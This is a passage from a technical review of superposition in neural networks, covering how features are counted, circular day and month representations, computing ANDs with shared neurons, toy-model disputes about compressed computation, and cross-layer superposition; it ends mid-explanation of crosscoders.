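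Differences in what the next layer can compute give a reason to prefer one description. Olah's example is a neuron that responds to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. With one neuron per combination, a single neuron in the next layer can do this by giving weight to the neurons for those two combinations. With the eight-neuron code it can't, because its inputs from a black circle and a white triangle always add up to the same total as its inputs from a black triangle and a white circle. The next layer can still compute a combination by applying a ReLU to "red" plus "circle" minus 1. But it can directly use only the colours and shapes, so eight is the more natural count here.

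The 16-neuron code shows the opposite mistake. A linear probe can detect red exactly by adding up the four neurons for red objects, but Olah thinks this code shouldn't count as having a "red" feature. If we counted every property a probe can detect, we would have 24 features (16 combinations, four colours and four shapes). That is more than the 16 dimensions, even though each neuron stands for exactly one object.

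### Composition and superposition

Olah uses these codes to distinguish two ideas that researchers often group together as "distributed representations". Composition represents an object by combining features that also occur in other objects, as when "red" and "circle" together represent a red circle. Superposition represents more features than there are neurons by letting features share neurons, as the four-neuron code does with the 16 combinations. Both spread each object over several neurons and need fewer than 16 neurons to represent all 16 combinations.

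The two representations differ in what they allow a network to do. A network that has learned separate features for "red" and "circle" can represent a red circle it has never seen, and can apply what it has learned about red things to it. The four-digit code can label 16 unrelated objects, but the code for one object gives no information about the others, and a linear probe generally can't pick out all the red ones.

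Superposition also limits composition, because a layer that holds many features cannot let them all combine freely. Eight on/off neurons have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, *n* features need 2ⁿ patterns, so eight neurons can hold only eight features. If only one feature is present at a time, each feature needs one pattern, so the neurons can hold up to 256 features.

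Most cases lie in between. The coloured shapes use only 16 of the 256 patterns, because an object has exactly one colour and one shape. A network could use the other patterns to store more features. Olah describes this as an informal version of compressed sensing's results on sparsity, since sparse features seldom combine. Thorpe's remaining code mixes the two strategies by letting the colours share some neurons and the shapes share others. For example, neurons A and B together might represent "green", and neurons D and E "square".

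In a trained network, it is often unclear whether a direction represents one feature or a combination of several. Mistaking one for the other can greatly change the feature count, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of features being combined.

### Counting tokens at the output

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats each token in a language model's vocabulary as one feature. It examines the output head, the final set of weights, which has one row for each token. The model multiplies each row with the last activation vector to score that token as the next one. Language models have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so if tokens are features, the head is in superposition unless training shrinks most of its rows to zero. A researcher could predict this from the model's specifications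 before training.

Liu and colleagues wanted to explain neural scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss (its prediction error) falls regularly as the model grows. They adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so that some features occur more often than others, and they controlled how many features it represented by penalising or encouraging long directions. Under what they call weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, and its loss depends on how often the others occur. Under strong superposition, it represents all the features with some overlap, and its loss is inversely proportional to the width *m* over a wide range of feature frequencies.

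The two cases make different predictions for language. Token frequencies fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank, so that the tenth most common token is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one. With frequencies like these, the toy model's loss falls slowly with width under weak superposition and roughly as 1/m under strong superposition. Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with

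L = C/m^α + (a part that doesn't depend on model size)

and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore cuts the first part by nearly half. From published results on another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

They also measured the overlaps between the head's rows, after scaling each row to length 1. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. This agrees with the toy model, but it is weak evidence about how training arranged the rows, because for 50,000 directions in 512 dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be below about 0.0019, and random directions give about 0.0020.

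A separate problem is that tokens may not be the right features. Olah's classic example of composition is word vectors, which have directions for properties such as gender and plural. If the row for "queens" is mostly a sum of directions for "royal", "female" and "plural", then tokens are combinations of features, like the coloured shapes, and there may be far fewer than 50,000 underlying features. The overlaps are consistent with this, because rows that are random combinations of 512 properties, each with its own orthogonal direction, would also have an average squared overlap of about 1/512. The head would then be in superposition if we count tokens as features, but not if we count properties.

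Liu and colleagues measured no overlaps in the intermediate layers, so their result doesn't show whether the residual stream after layer 6 carries more features than dimensions. A list of tokens would also leave out many of the features that interest researchers there, such as the language of a text. We can't infer from the exponent how many features these layers carry either, even though the loss depends on the whole network. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues assume the loss has one part due to limited width and another due to limited processing in the layers. They argue the two parts should be similar in size in models with a sensible ratio of width to depth, but they don't know how the second part depends on depth. The fit is consistent with their explanation, but it can't be used to separate the output head's contribution from that of the earlier layers.

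### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that some features need several dimensions, not the single direction assumed so far. It calls such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Location might be reducible, because it splits into latitude and longitude if these are independent. The breed of a dog is also reducible if each breed has its own axis, because a dog has only one breed.

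This definition gives an answer for the eight-neuron code, but the answer depends on the data. If all 16 combinations are equally common, colour and shape are independent, so the object splits into a colour and a shape, which split further into eight features. If nearly every circle is red and nearly every square is blue, colour and shape aren't independent, so the object doesn't split into a colour and a shape.

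Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. They grouped similar latents from sparse autoencoders and scored how hard each group was to split. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in calendar order. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on that score. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger language model.

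A circle in a plot doesn't show that the model uses the circle, so Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

They then changed the activations of the two successful models in the following steps:

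1. At the word for the starting day, they found a plane in which the seven days lie on a circle.
2. They replaced the activation's position in this plane with the point for a different day.
3. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all the questions, so that the model couldn't get the original day from elsewhere.
4. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the original answer to the answer for the new day.

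In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation vector at that word. When they moved the activation to other points in the plane, including points far from the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that the plane carries the information the models use to answer these questions, but weaker evidence about how the models calculate the answers. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents cyclic concepts in a circle but doesn't use the circle for the computation.

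A circle can also arise from separate one-dimensional features. Prieto and colleagues found this with both artificial data and real month names. In their Wikipedia passages, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and a plot of the main patterns of variation shows the months in a circle even before a network is trained. An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, trained on these passages, learned 12 month directions in the same circular arrangement. A linear decoder recovered each month with an R² of about 0.98. Each month is a separate feature, and the circle reflects which months people mention together.

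Correlations can't explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Each pair of numbers occurred only once in the data, so the inputs weren't correlated, but the network still arranged the numbers in a circle. They explain this by distinguishing features that record whether something is present from features that record a value. The network needs the sine and cosine of an angle to do the addition, and plotting these against each other gives a circle. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the directions for such values, and to 3% when they removed only those directions.

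They suggest checking whether an arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This test probably can't distinguish between the two explanations for the months in Mistral. Neighboring months also occur together in text, and the questions call for cyclic arithmetic, so both explanations predict a circle. The intervention by Engels and colleagues can't distinguish between them either. Moving from Monday's point to Thursday's could equally mean changing the value of one two-dimensional feature, or turning off a "Monday" feature and turning on a "Thursday" feature in the same plane.

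If the circle stands for a continuous value, points between two days should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but adding a clock time moved a day by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours.

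Gupta and colleagues also tested uncertainty, with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. They conclude that the days behave like seven separate states, each with its own direction from the centre. They note that days are already discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. Their result doesn't refute Engels and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require continuity, but it removes one reason for treating the days as a single quantity.

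### Counting features with several dimensions

The same activations in the plane that represents the days of the week can be described in three ways. If each day is a feature, the plane holds seven features in two dimensions, which is superposition in the sense of having more features than dimensions. If the day of the week is one two-dimensional feature, there is no superposition. If the features are the sine and cosine of an angle, there are two features in two dimensions, and there is also no superposition.

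Multidimensional features also make it misleading to compare the number of features with the width. Suppose a site of width 512 carries 300 features that each need a plane of their own. There are fewer features than dimensions, but the features need 600 dimensions in total, so at most 256 of their planes can be mutually orthogonal. A better version of the counting definition compares the total number of dimensions the features need with *m*. For one-dimensional features, it gives the same answer as the original.

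Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis, in which an activation vector is a sum of many more irreducible features than there are dimensions. In this version, each feature has its own small subspace, and these subspaces are nearly orthogonal. The paper calls this stricter than the original hypothesis, because one can always write a multidimensional feature as several one-dimensional ones. Directions within one subspace, such as those for neighbouring weekdays, may overlap a great deal, but this does not count as interference between features.

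Even with this rule, someone has to decide how many dimensions a concept needs. Modell tested this for time, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. He trained a probe to find any functions of the year that a linear decoder could read from the activations of Llama 2 7B, rather than to predict the year itself. It found several, some of which it could read more accurately than the year. The first five were enough to roughly separate the decades. One could therefore describe the same part of the activation space as one concept, five linearly readable features or seven decades, and only the decades outnumber the five dimensions.

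How much this matters for a whole layer depends on how common multidimensional features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. If nearly all features have one dimension, counting dimensions instead of features will hardly change the total. But if many groups of apparently separate features are really single concepts, as the days of the week might be, counting each direction as a feature could greatly overstate how many features a layer represents.

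## Is storing features the same as computing with them?

The definitions so far concern features that a layer already holds, but an earlier step must have computed those features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) separates superposition in storing features from superposition in computing them. In representational superposition, the network packs features it has already computed into fewer dimensions so that a later layer can recover them. In computational superposition, a layer's neurons compute more features than there are neurons.

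### Dimensions for storage, neurons for computation

To identify superposition, we compare the number of features with the residual stream's width for storage in the stream, and with the number of neurons for computation. In the language models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, each MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as in the small transformer with 2,048 neurons and a width of 512.

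Suppose one MLP in that transformer computes 1,500 new features and adds them to the stream. The stream has only 512 dimensions, so it must hold them in superposition, but each feature could have its own neuron in the MLP. Conversely, if a network has a stream of width 1,000 and only 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, the stream has enough dimensions to store each result separately, but there are too few neurons for each function to have its own.

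A network needs neurons only to compute nonlinear functions of its features. If an animal is never both a cat and a dog, "cat or dog" is the sum of two features, which a linear decoder can read. The feature "social security" is nonlinear. If *x* and *y* stand for "social" and the "security" that follows it, each 0 or 1, the feature should be 1 only when both are 1, which is the logical operation AND. A weighted sum of *x* and *y* plus a constant can't compute this exactly. The closest one, (x + y)/2 − 1/4, is off by 1/4 in all four cases. A single neuron computing ReLU(x + y − 1) is right in all four, as it was for "red" and "circle".

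An accurate linear probe for "social security" doesn't show that the network has computed that feature, because the rule "x + y > 1.5" classifies all four cases correctly before any neuron has acted. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the strict test that Garg and colleagues use for storage: a linear reading, here with a constant added, must be within ε of the feature's value on every allowed input. Even this test requires computation only if ε is below 1/4, because a linear reading of the original words passes at 1/4 or above.

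Sharing a neuron also causes a new kind of interference. Suppose one neuron serves both "social security" and "prime factors" by computing

ReLU(social + security + prime + factors − 1)

It correctly outputs 1 for both phrases, but it also outputs 1 for "social factors". In storage, the error from two features together is the sum of their separate errors. Here, "social" and "factors" cause no error alone, but together they cause one as large as the signal. Gurnee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers didn't fully understand how nonlinearities add interference, and understood neuron superposition less well than storage.

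### Computing the AND of every pair

Hänni and colleagues show that a layer can nevertheless compute far more ANDs than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. Their task, universal AND, starts with *d* features, each 0 or 1, with at most *k* present at once. The layer must compute the AND of every pair. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would take that many neurons.

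Their construction uses *n* neurons and works as follows:

1. For each neuron and each feature, make a connection of weight 1 with probability p = (log d)²/√n. Otherwise, set the weight to 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its output is then ReLU(number of its features that are present − 1).
3. To read "A and B", find all the neurons that have connections from both A and B. There are about p²n = (log d)⁴ of them.
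4. Average their outputs.

For a small example, take 1,000 features, 2,000 neurons and p = 0.1. Each neuron reads about 100 features, and about 2,000 × 0.1² = 20 neurons read both A and B. Suppose one of these 20 also reads C and D.

| Features present | Output of this neuron | Expected average over the 20 neurons | Correct value of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
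| A and C | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| C and D | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The average of the 20 neurons distinguishes "A and B" from "A and C", which the single neuron can't do. Only about two of the 20 also read C. When A and C are present, those two output 1 and the other 18 output 0, so the average is 2/20 = 0.1. The same 2,000 neurons also handle every other pair, with a different set of about 20 for each pair.

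The construction needs sparse inputs. If A is present without B, every other feature that is present raises the reading by about 0.1. With nine others present, the reading is about 0.9, nearly the same as when only A and B are present. With more neurons, the construction uses a smaller *p*, and the error falls roughly as 1/√n. Word pairs are an especially easy case. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a token can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors", so these two features never interfere by being present together.

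The figures in the table are averages. Among 499,500 pairs, some will share far fewer than 20 neurons, or will share most of those neurons with a third feature. The powers of log *d* in the construction make it very likely that all the pairs work.

### How many neurons universal AND needs

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for fixed *k* and ε and large enough *d*, about 1/ε² times some power of log *d* neurons are enough. This assumes each input feature has its own axis. The number of ANDs grows as d², so the layer can compute far more features than it has neurons. Its activations then also hold those features in superposition.

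The proof uses a number of neurons proportional to (log d)⁸/ε². If the constant of proportionality is 1 and ε is 0.1, that is more than one neuron per pair until *d* reaches roughly 400,000. The number actually needed may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving for a small network.

If the input features are in superposition, the layer first has to read them from overlapping directions, so it needs more neurons. For this case, the paper's theorem gives about √d/ε² neurons, up to powers of log *d*, while its abstract gives about d^(2/3). A rough estimate supports the larger figure, d^(2/3), for the construction described. Each neuron adds up about *pd* imperfect readings, and with random directions in *n* dimensions, each reading has an error of about 1/√n with a random sign. The total error is then about √(pd/n). Since *p* is roughly 1/√n, this is small only if *n* is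 well above d^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues also obtain a width of about d^(2/3) × k² for deep networks that alternate AND layers with layers that clean up the accumulated errors.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights lets a linear decoder read every AND, so being able to read an AND doesn't show that the network uses it. Among other limits of their model, they note that real features may not be strictly on or off and that many may not be sparse.

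### Why choosing what to compute takes more neurons

With a fixed number of features present at once, a layer can store *d'* features in a number of dimensions proportional to log *d'*. Universal AND also needs only a power of log *d* when the inputs have their own axes, but it is a single task, so it doesn't show that computing in general takes almost as few dimensions as storing. A network usually has to compute particular combinations and send each result to a particular place, so its weights must specify which combinations and which places.

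Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, turn this into a lower bound. They consider an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a family by changing only its parameters. In their main family, each task is an ordered list of *d'* ANDs, each taking two of *d* features. Two different tasks can't use the same parameters, since the network would then give the same outputs for both. The parameters therefore need enough possible settings to give each task its own, which takes at least

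log₂(number of tasks in the family)

bits for almost all tasks. For lists of ANDs, this grows at least in proportion to d' log d'. The bound has the same form if the network is wrong on a limited fraction of inputs, because the family contains many tasks that differ on more inputs than the errors could account for.

Each MLP in the small transformer has 2 × 512 × 2,048, or about 2.1 million, weights, which hold 16.8 million bits at 8 bits each. If the stream carries 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs of features, and specifying a pair takes about 25.6 bits. The MLP can therefore compute at most about 656,000 arbitrarily chosen ANDs in a specified order, or about 320 per neuron. This limit is based only on how much the weights can specify, and interference may make the achievable number much lower.

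To get a bound on neurons instead of bits, Adler and Shavit assume that each layer has an *n* × *n* weight matrix and that each parameter takes a constant number of bits. With a fixed number of layers, the network has about n² parameters, so n² must be at least proportional to d' log d'. The number of neurons must then be at least proportional to

√(d' log d')

Ignoring constants, storing a million features takes about 14 neurons, and computing with them takes about 3,700. For a trillion features, the figures are about 28 and 5.3 million. Adler and Shavit call this an exponential gap between storing and computing.

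Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the bound, using about √d' × log d' neurons and a constant number of layers. Inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition, at most two input features are present, and the network makes no errors. When each feature appears in only a few ANDs, the construction assigns each AND its own random set of neurons. Both of the AND's inputs connect to that set, a bias of −1 keeps the neurons inactive unless both inputs are present, and the next step averages over the set. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each input has a random set instead, and an AND uses the neurons where its two inputs' sets overlap. Adler and Shavit use a version of that method for features that appear in many ANDs, because a feature connected to hundreds of separate sets would disturb too many neurons.

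The two papers' results are compatible. In the basis-aligned version of universal AND, the input weights form a *d* × *n* matrix, which has many more entries than an *n* × *n* matrix. More importantly, the task doesn't require the layer to specify which pairs to use. To get 1,000 particular ANDs, you have to specify them in the readout, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the readout weights as part of the layer.

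### Limits of Adler and Shavit's bound

The bound also applies to a task that involves no new features. Adler and Shavit prove it for permutations, where the output is the input features in a different order. A permutation is linear, so it needs a ReLU only to remove interference. The bound holds because the architecture must be able to produce any of the *d*! possible orders. Adler and Shavit's distinction between "storing" and "computing" is therefore between holding features in one fixed code and being able to rearrange them in any way. This differs somewhat from the distinction Gurnee and colleagues draw between compression and nonlinear functions.

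For the same reason, we can't use the bound to work out how many neurons one particular task needs. A list of ANDs with a regular pattern may have a short description and need far fewer parameters than a typical list. Shi and colleagues therefore state the separation only for specified families of sparse tasks on on/off features, and for a fixed-depth network that can perform every task in the family.

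The number of bits needed also depends on whether the outputs must be in a particular order. For 1,000 ANDs of 1,000 features, specifying the pairs and their order takes about 18,900 bits, while specifying only the set of pairs takes about 10,400. If the set contains every possible pair, specifying it takes no bits. The conversion to neurons also fails if the weight matrices aren't square or if parameters have unlimited precision. *Compressed Computation* (2025), for example, describes a toy model of universal AND that has limited neurons but plenty of parameters, so it stays far from Adler and Shavit's limits.

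Their matching construction works for any number *v* of features present at once, but the resources it needs include a factor of about v × 2^v, which is already about 10,000 for ten features. Neither the bound nor the construction covers features with continuous strengths.

### A toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

Whether training produces computation in superposition is an experimental question, and three papers on the same toy model have reached different answers. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three, so the disagreement comes partly from a group of researchers correcting its own earlier work.

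Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built the model to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. It has 100 inputs, most of them 0 at any time and the rest between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix turns the inputs into a residual stream of width 1,000. One MLP with 50 neurons adds its output to the stream, and the transpose of the random matrix converts the stream back into 100 numbers. For each input xᵢ, the correct output is

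xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The stream already carries xᵢ, so the MLP apparently only has to compute 100 ReLU functions. With one neuron for each of 50 functions, it could compute half of them perfectly and ignore the rest. Braun and colleagues used this as a baseline, and their trained network had a lower mean squared error. Each function used several of the trained network's neurons, and each neuron contributed to several functions.

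This looks like computation in superposition, which should depend on the inputs being sparse. They called it "compressed computation" instead because they suspected that their network's solution depended on sparsity less than it should. Their experiments didn't confirm this or rule it out.

### Where the advantage came from

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the path around the MLP. The random directions in the stream are only nearly orthogonal. If the directions for inputs 3 and 7 have a cosine of 0.03, and only input 7 is present, at strength 1, the stream contributes 0.03 to output 3. That output should be 0, so the MLP has to add −0.03 to correct it.

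The MLP's actual target is therefore not ReLU(x) but

ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix *M* contains these small corrections. They are linear, and they mix each input into the other outputs. Bhagat and colleagues replaced the whole network with a single MLP trained on this target and reproduced the original results. They could then change *M* while keeping the 100 ReLU functions the same:

- With *M* set to 0, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
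- A random *M* worked about as well as the one from the original network.
- Larger entries in *M* gave a lower loss, until their standard deviation reached about 0.03. Beyond that, the loss rose again.
- When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without, its loss immediately returned to the baseline.

The last test rules out the possibility that the mixing merely helps training find a good solution to the 100 ReLU functions. If the network had found one, it should have kept its advantage on the clean target.

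Mixing can lower the loss even with two inputs and one neuron. In this example, the targets are ReLU(x₁) + 0.2x₂ and ReLU(x₂) + 0.2x₁, and exactly one input is present at a time, with value 1 or −1. The neuron can respond to input 1 alone, or it can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and send the same amount to both outputs. The table gives the total squared error over the four possible input pairs, with the best output weights for each option.

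| Target | Neuron serves input 1 only | Neuron responds to both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReLU plus mixing | 1.12 | 0.72 |

With mixing, the shared neuron sends 0.6 to both outputs whether input 1 or input 2 is present, so it doesn't distinguish the two inputs and hasn't computed two ReLU functions. Its loss on this target is still much lower than that of the neuron that serves only input 1. Mixing makes the correct outputs for the two inputs more alike, so one response fits both better.

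The tie on the clean target also holds for larger networks. Suppose exactly one input is present, at strength 1, and the neurons have no biases. Fifty neurons followed by a linear readout can produce only 50 independent output patterns, so the squared errors for 100 inputs add up to at least 50. The baseline, which computes the correct output for half the inputs and ignores the rest, has a total error of exactly 50. The same limit kept the linear R² values of uncorrelated features from adding up to more than the number of dimensions. In this very sparse case, no arrangement of shared neurons can beat the baseline on squared error, so a network that shares its neurons usefully couldn't be identified by that measure.

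Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain the original network. The weights they built from *M* alone beat the baseline and reproduced how the loss changes with the size of *M*, but the trained network still did better. They also used the baseline's clean-target loss as a reference throughout, without adjusting it for the mixing. The "(probably)" in their title is fair, because the tests show that the advantage depends on *M* but don't show everything the trained weights do with it.

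They also found a network that beats the baseline on the clean target without sharing neurons in this way. When inputs are present at least about 20% of the time, training produces a network that uses one neuron for each of half the inputs. For the other half, it outputs a roughly constant value built from the activity of the neurons it already has. Outputting an average value gives a lower loss than outputting 0, and a hand-built network that uses this strategy matches or beats the trained one. A loss below the baseline can therefore also mean the baseline was too weak.

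### A shared code under a different loss

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the path around the MLP, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each of the 100 inputs was present 2% of the time. When trained on squared error, the 50 neurons again computed half of the functions and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, the network handled all 100 functions about equally well. Training with every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

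A higher exponent penalises one large error more heavily relative to many small ones. An error of 1 adds 1 to either loss, but an error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared loss and only 0.0001 to the fourth-power loss. Ignoring a function causes large errors, while sharing neurons causes many small ones, so a higher exponent favours sharing. On the fourth-power loss, computing only half the functions was about 28 times worse than the trained network, and adding a constant for the other half reduced this only to about 26 times.

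Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights recover the input from which neurons are strongly active. To test this, they moved the activations that one input produces onto another input's neurons. For every pair of inputs with sets of equal size, the largest output was then the one for the second input.

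They then rebuilt the network from a simple description, with one weight for connections inside an input's set, another for connections outside it, and a third number to scale the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's with the trained network's own sets, and 1.12 times with sets designed by hand to overlap as little as possible. This result is much stronger evidence than the loss alone, because the description explains how 100 functions share 50 neurons and predicts what happens when someone changes the activations. The description resembles the random codes of Hänni and colleagues, although those compute ANDs of on/off features.

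The shared code has a drawback that the fourth-power loss largely hides. When one input is present, the network produces only about 0.81 of the correct output. Fifty neurons can't produce even that much for each of 100 inputs without leaking into other outputs. The correct outputs sum to 81 across the 100 inputs, so the squares of all the responses must add up to at least 81²/50, or about 131. The squares of the correct outputs account for only 66 of this. That leaves a squared leak of about 0.66 per input, or roughly 0.08 in each of the other 99 outputs. The total squared error for an input at strength 1 is then at least 0.69, compared with an average of 0.5 for a network that handles only half the inputs.

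Whether this network computes 100 functions therefore depends on how you measure error, as it did for stored features. A linear readout of 50 neurons can't give 100 independent functions an average R² above 1/2, so the network fails a strict R² test. But when only one input is present, the network's largest output correctly identifies it, and every function gets a similar response. Language models are trained on neither of these losses, and their later layers can remove small leaks by applying further nonlinearities, so the two toy results don't settle which solution their MLPs learn.

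## Can one feature be spread across several layers?

The toy networks used to study computation have a single MLP, so the neurons that jointly compute a feature are all in the same layer. A language model has many MLPs that all add to the same residual stream, so the neurons that compute one feature could also be in different layers. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. It is hard to recognise because a feature can also appear in many layers for simpler reasons.

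### Persistence, amplification and joint formation

Suppose a researcher measures how strongly the small transformer's residual stream represents the feature "this text is about law" after each layer. The feature could appear at several layers in any of these ways:

- **Persistence.** Layer 2 computes the feature and adds its vector to the stream. The vector stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it.
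- **Amplification.** Layer 2 writes the feature weakly. Layer 3 reads it from the stream and adds more of the same vector.
- **Joint formation.** Layers 2 and 3 each compute part of the feature from information that was in the stream before layer 2. Neither part depends on the other.

Only joint formation is cross-layer superposition. The table gives example strengths for the feature. The last column gives its strength when the researcher hides layer 2's output from layer 3 but leaves it in the running sum.

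| | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 3, with layer 2's output hidden from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Amplification | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Joint formation | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A plot of a feature growing from layer to layer can't show whether later layers amplified an existing feature or several layers formed it together. Distinguishing the two requires intervening on the network.

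Forming a feature jointly across layers also doesn't require the network to compute more features than it has neurons. A network with more neurons than features could still divide one feature between two layers without any compression, just as a neuron can be polysemantic without compression. "Cross-layer superposition" is therefore a looser term than "superposition" in the counting sense.

### Why two layers can act as one

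The case for expecting joint formation comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Leaving attention aside, two successive MLPs turn a stream vector x into

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

If the second MLP ignores what the first one wrote, this becomes

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x)

Both MLPs now receive the same input, and the stream adds their outputs. In the small transformer, this gives the same result as one MLP with 4,096 neurons, regardless of which neurons are in which layer.

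Lindsey and colleagues describe successive layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection that lets the earlier layer influence the later one. They think a network might naturally spread a computation over layers if it has more layers than the computation has steps. For example, a feature that takes one step to compute could use neurons in any of the eight layers if its inputs are already in the stream and nothing uses the finished result until later.

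Whole layers are unlikely to be parallel in this way. The second MLP is unaffected by the first only if it reads from directions orthogonal to those the first writes to, and 2,048 neurons can easily read and write along all 512 dimensions. The few neurons that serve one feature can meet this condition more easily. Even then it usually holds only approximately, because most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, so anything an earlier layer writes slightly changes what the next one receives.

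### An AND construction spread over six layers

We can make the condition hold exactly by building a network by hand. The universal AND construction of Hänni and colleagues computes the AND of every pair of features by averaging the neurons that both features connect to. If there are 1,000 features and 2,400 neurons, and each feature connects to each neuron with probability 0.1, each pair of features shares about 2,400 × 0.1² = 24 neurons.

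We can assign each of these neurons at random to one of six MLPs instead of putting them all in one layer, so each MLP has about 400. We divide the residual stream into two orthogonal parts, one for the 1,000 input features and one for the results. Every neuron reads only from the input part and writes only to the results part. No MLP reads another's output, so the six together compute exactly what a single layer of 2,400 neurons would.

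A researcher who looks at one MLP sees about four of the 24 neurons for the pair "A and B". Suppose A is present with a third feature C, but B is absent. As in the single-layer version, the reading then averages about 0.1 instead of 0, because some of the pair's neurons also read C. Its standard deviation across different choices of C is

- 0.3/√24 ≈ 0.06 when reading all 24 neurons
- 0.3/√4 = 0.15 when reading the four in one layer.

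The one-layer reading is therefore √6, or about 2.4, times noisier, which makes false alarms far more common. If a reading of at least 0.5 counts as "A and B", about 5% of the possible choices of C cause a false alarm when the researcher reads four neurons, compared with fewer than one in a million when the researcher reads all 24. The problem is worse for some pairs, because a given layer has about a 1% chance of containing none of a pair's neurons.

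These figures depend on the errors of different neurons being independent, as they are with random connections. If errors in different layers tended to rise and fall together, combining the layers would help less.

The residual stream adds up the layers' contributions, so reading it gives a different result from reading one MLP's neurons. When A and B are both present, the reading in the stream is about 0.5 after the third MLP and reaches 1 after the sixth. An autoencoder trained on the stream after the third MLP would therefore be trained on partial results. After the last MLP, every result is complete and can be read from a single activation site, even though its computation was spread over six layers.

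This network shows that cross-layer superposition is possible, but it doesn't show that training produces it. The network is also far from realistic, because the stream would need about half a million dimensions to give each of the 499,500 pairs its own, and packing the results into fewer dimensions would add interference.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a smaller example in a language model with one layer, trained to activate few neurons at a time. One neuron responded to three kinds of input: "it" followed by "'s", "and" followed by a slash, and "many" or "some" followed by "of". No other neuron distinguished them, yet the model made sensible predictions for each, because its final weights are applied to the sum of the neuron's output and everything else in the stream, including the vector for the current token. The researchers regard this as a case of a more general issue,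 cross-layer superposition, and list building a toy language model that exhibits it as an open problem.

The theory is also less developed for features spread across several layers than for features in one layer. The limits on how many features fit into a given width apply to one site. To extend them, someone would first have to specify which activations from which layers form the joint representation. Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for such a representation.

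### How a crosscoder reads and writes several layers

A sparse autoencoder looks at one site, so a feature that persists through 18 layers will probably appear as 18 separate latents in 18 autoencoders. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder to represent it with one latent. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activation vectors at the different layers, a crosscoder works as follows:

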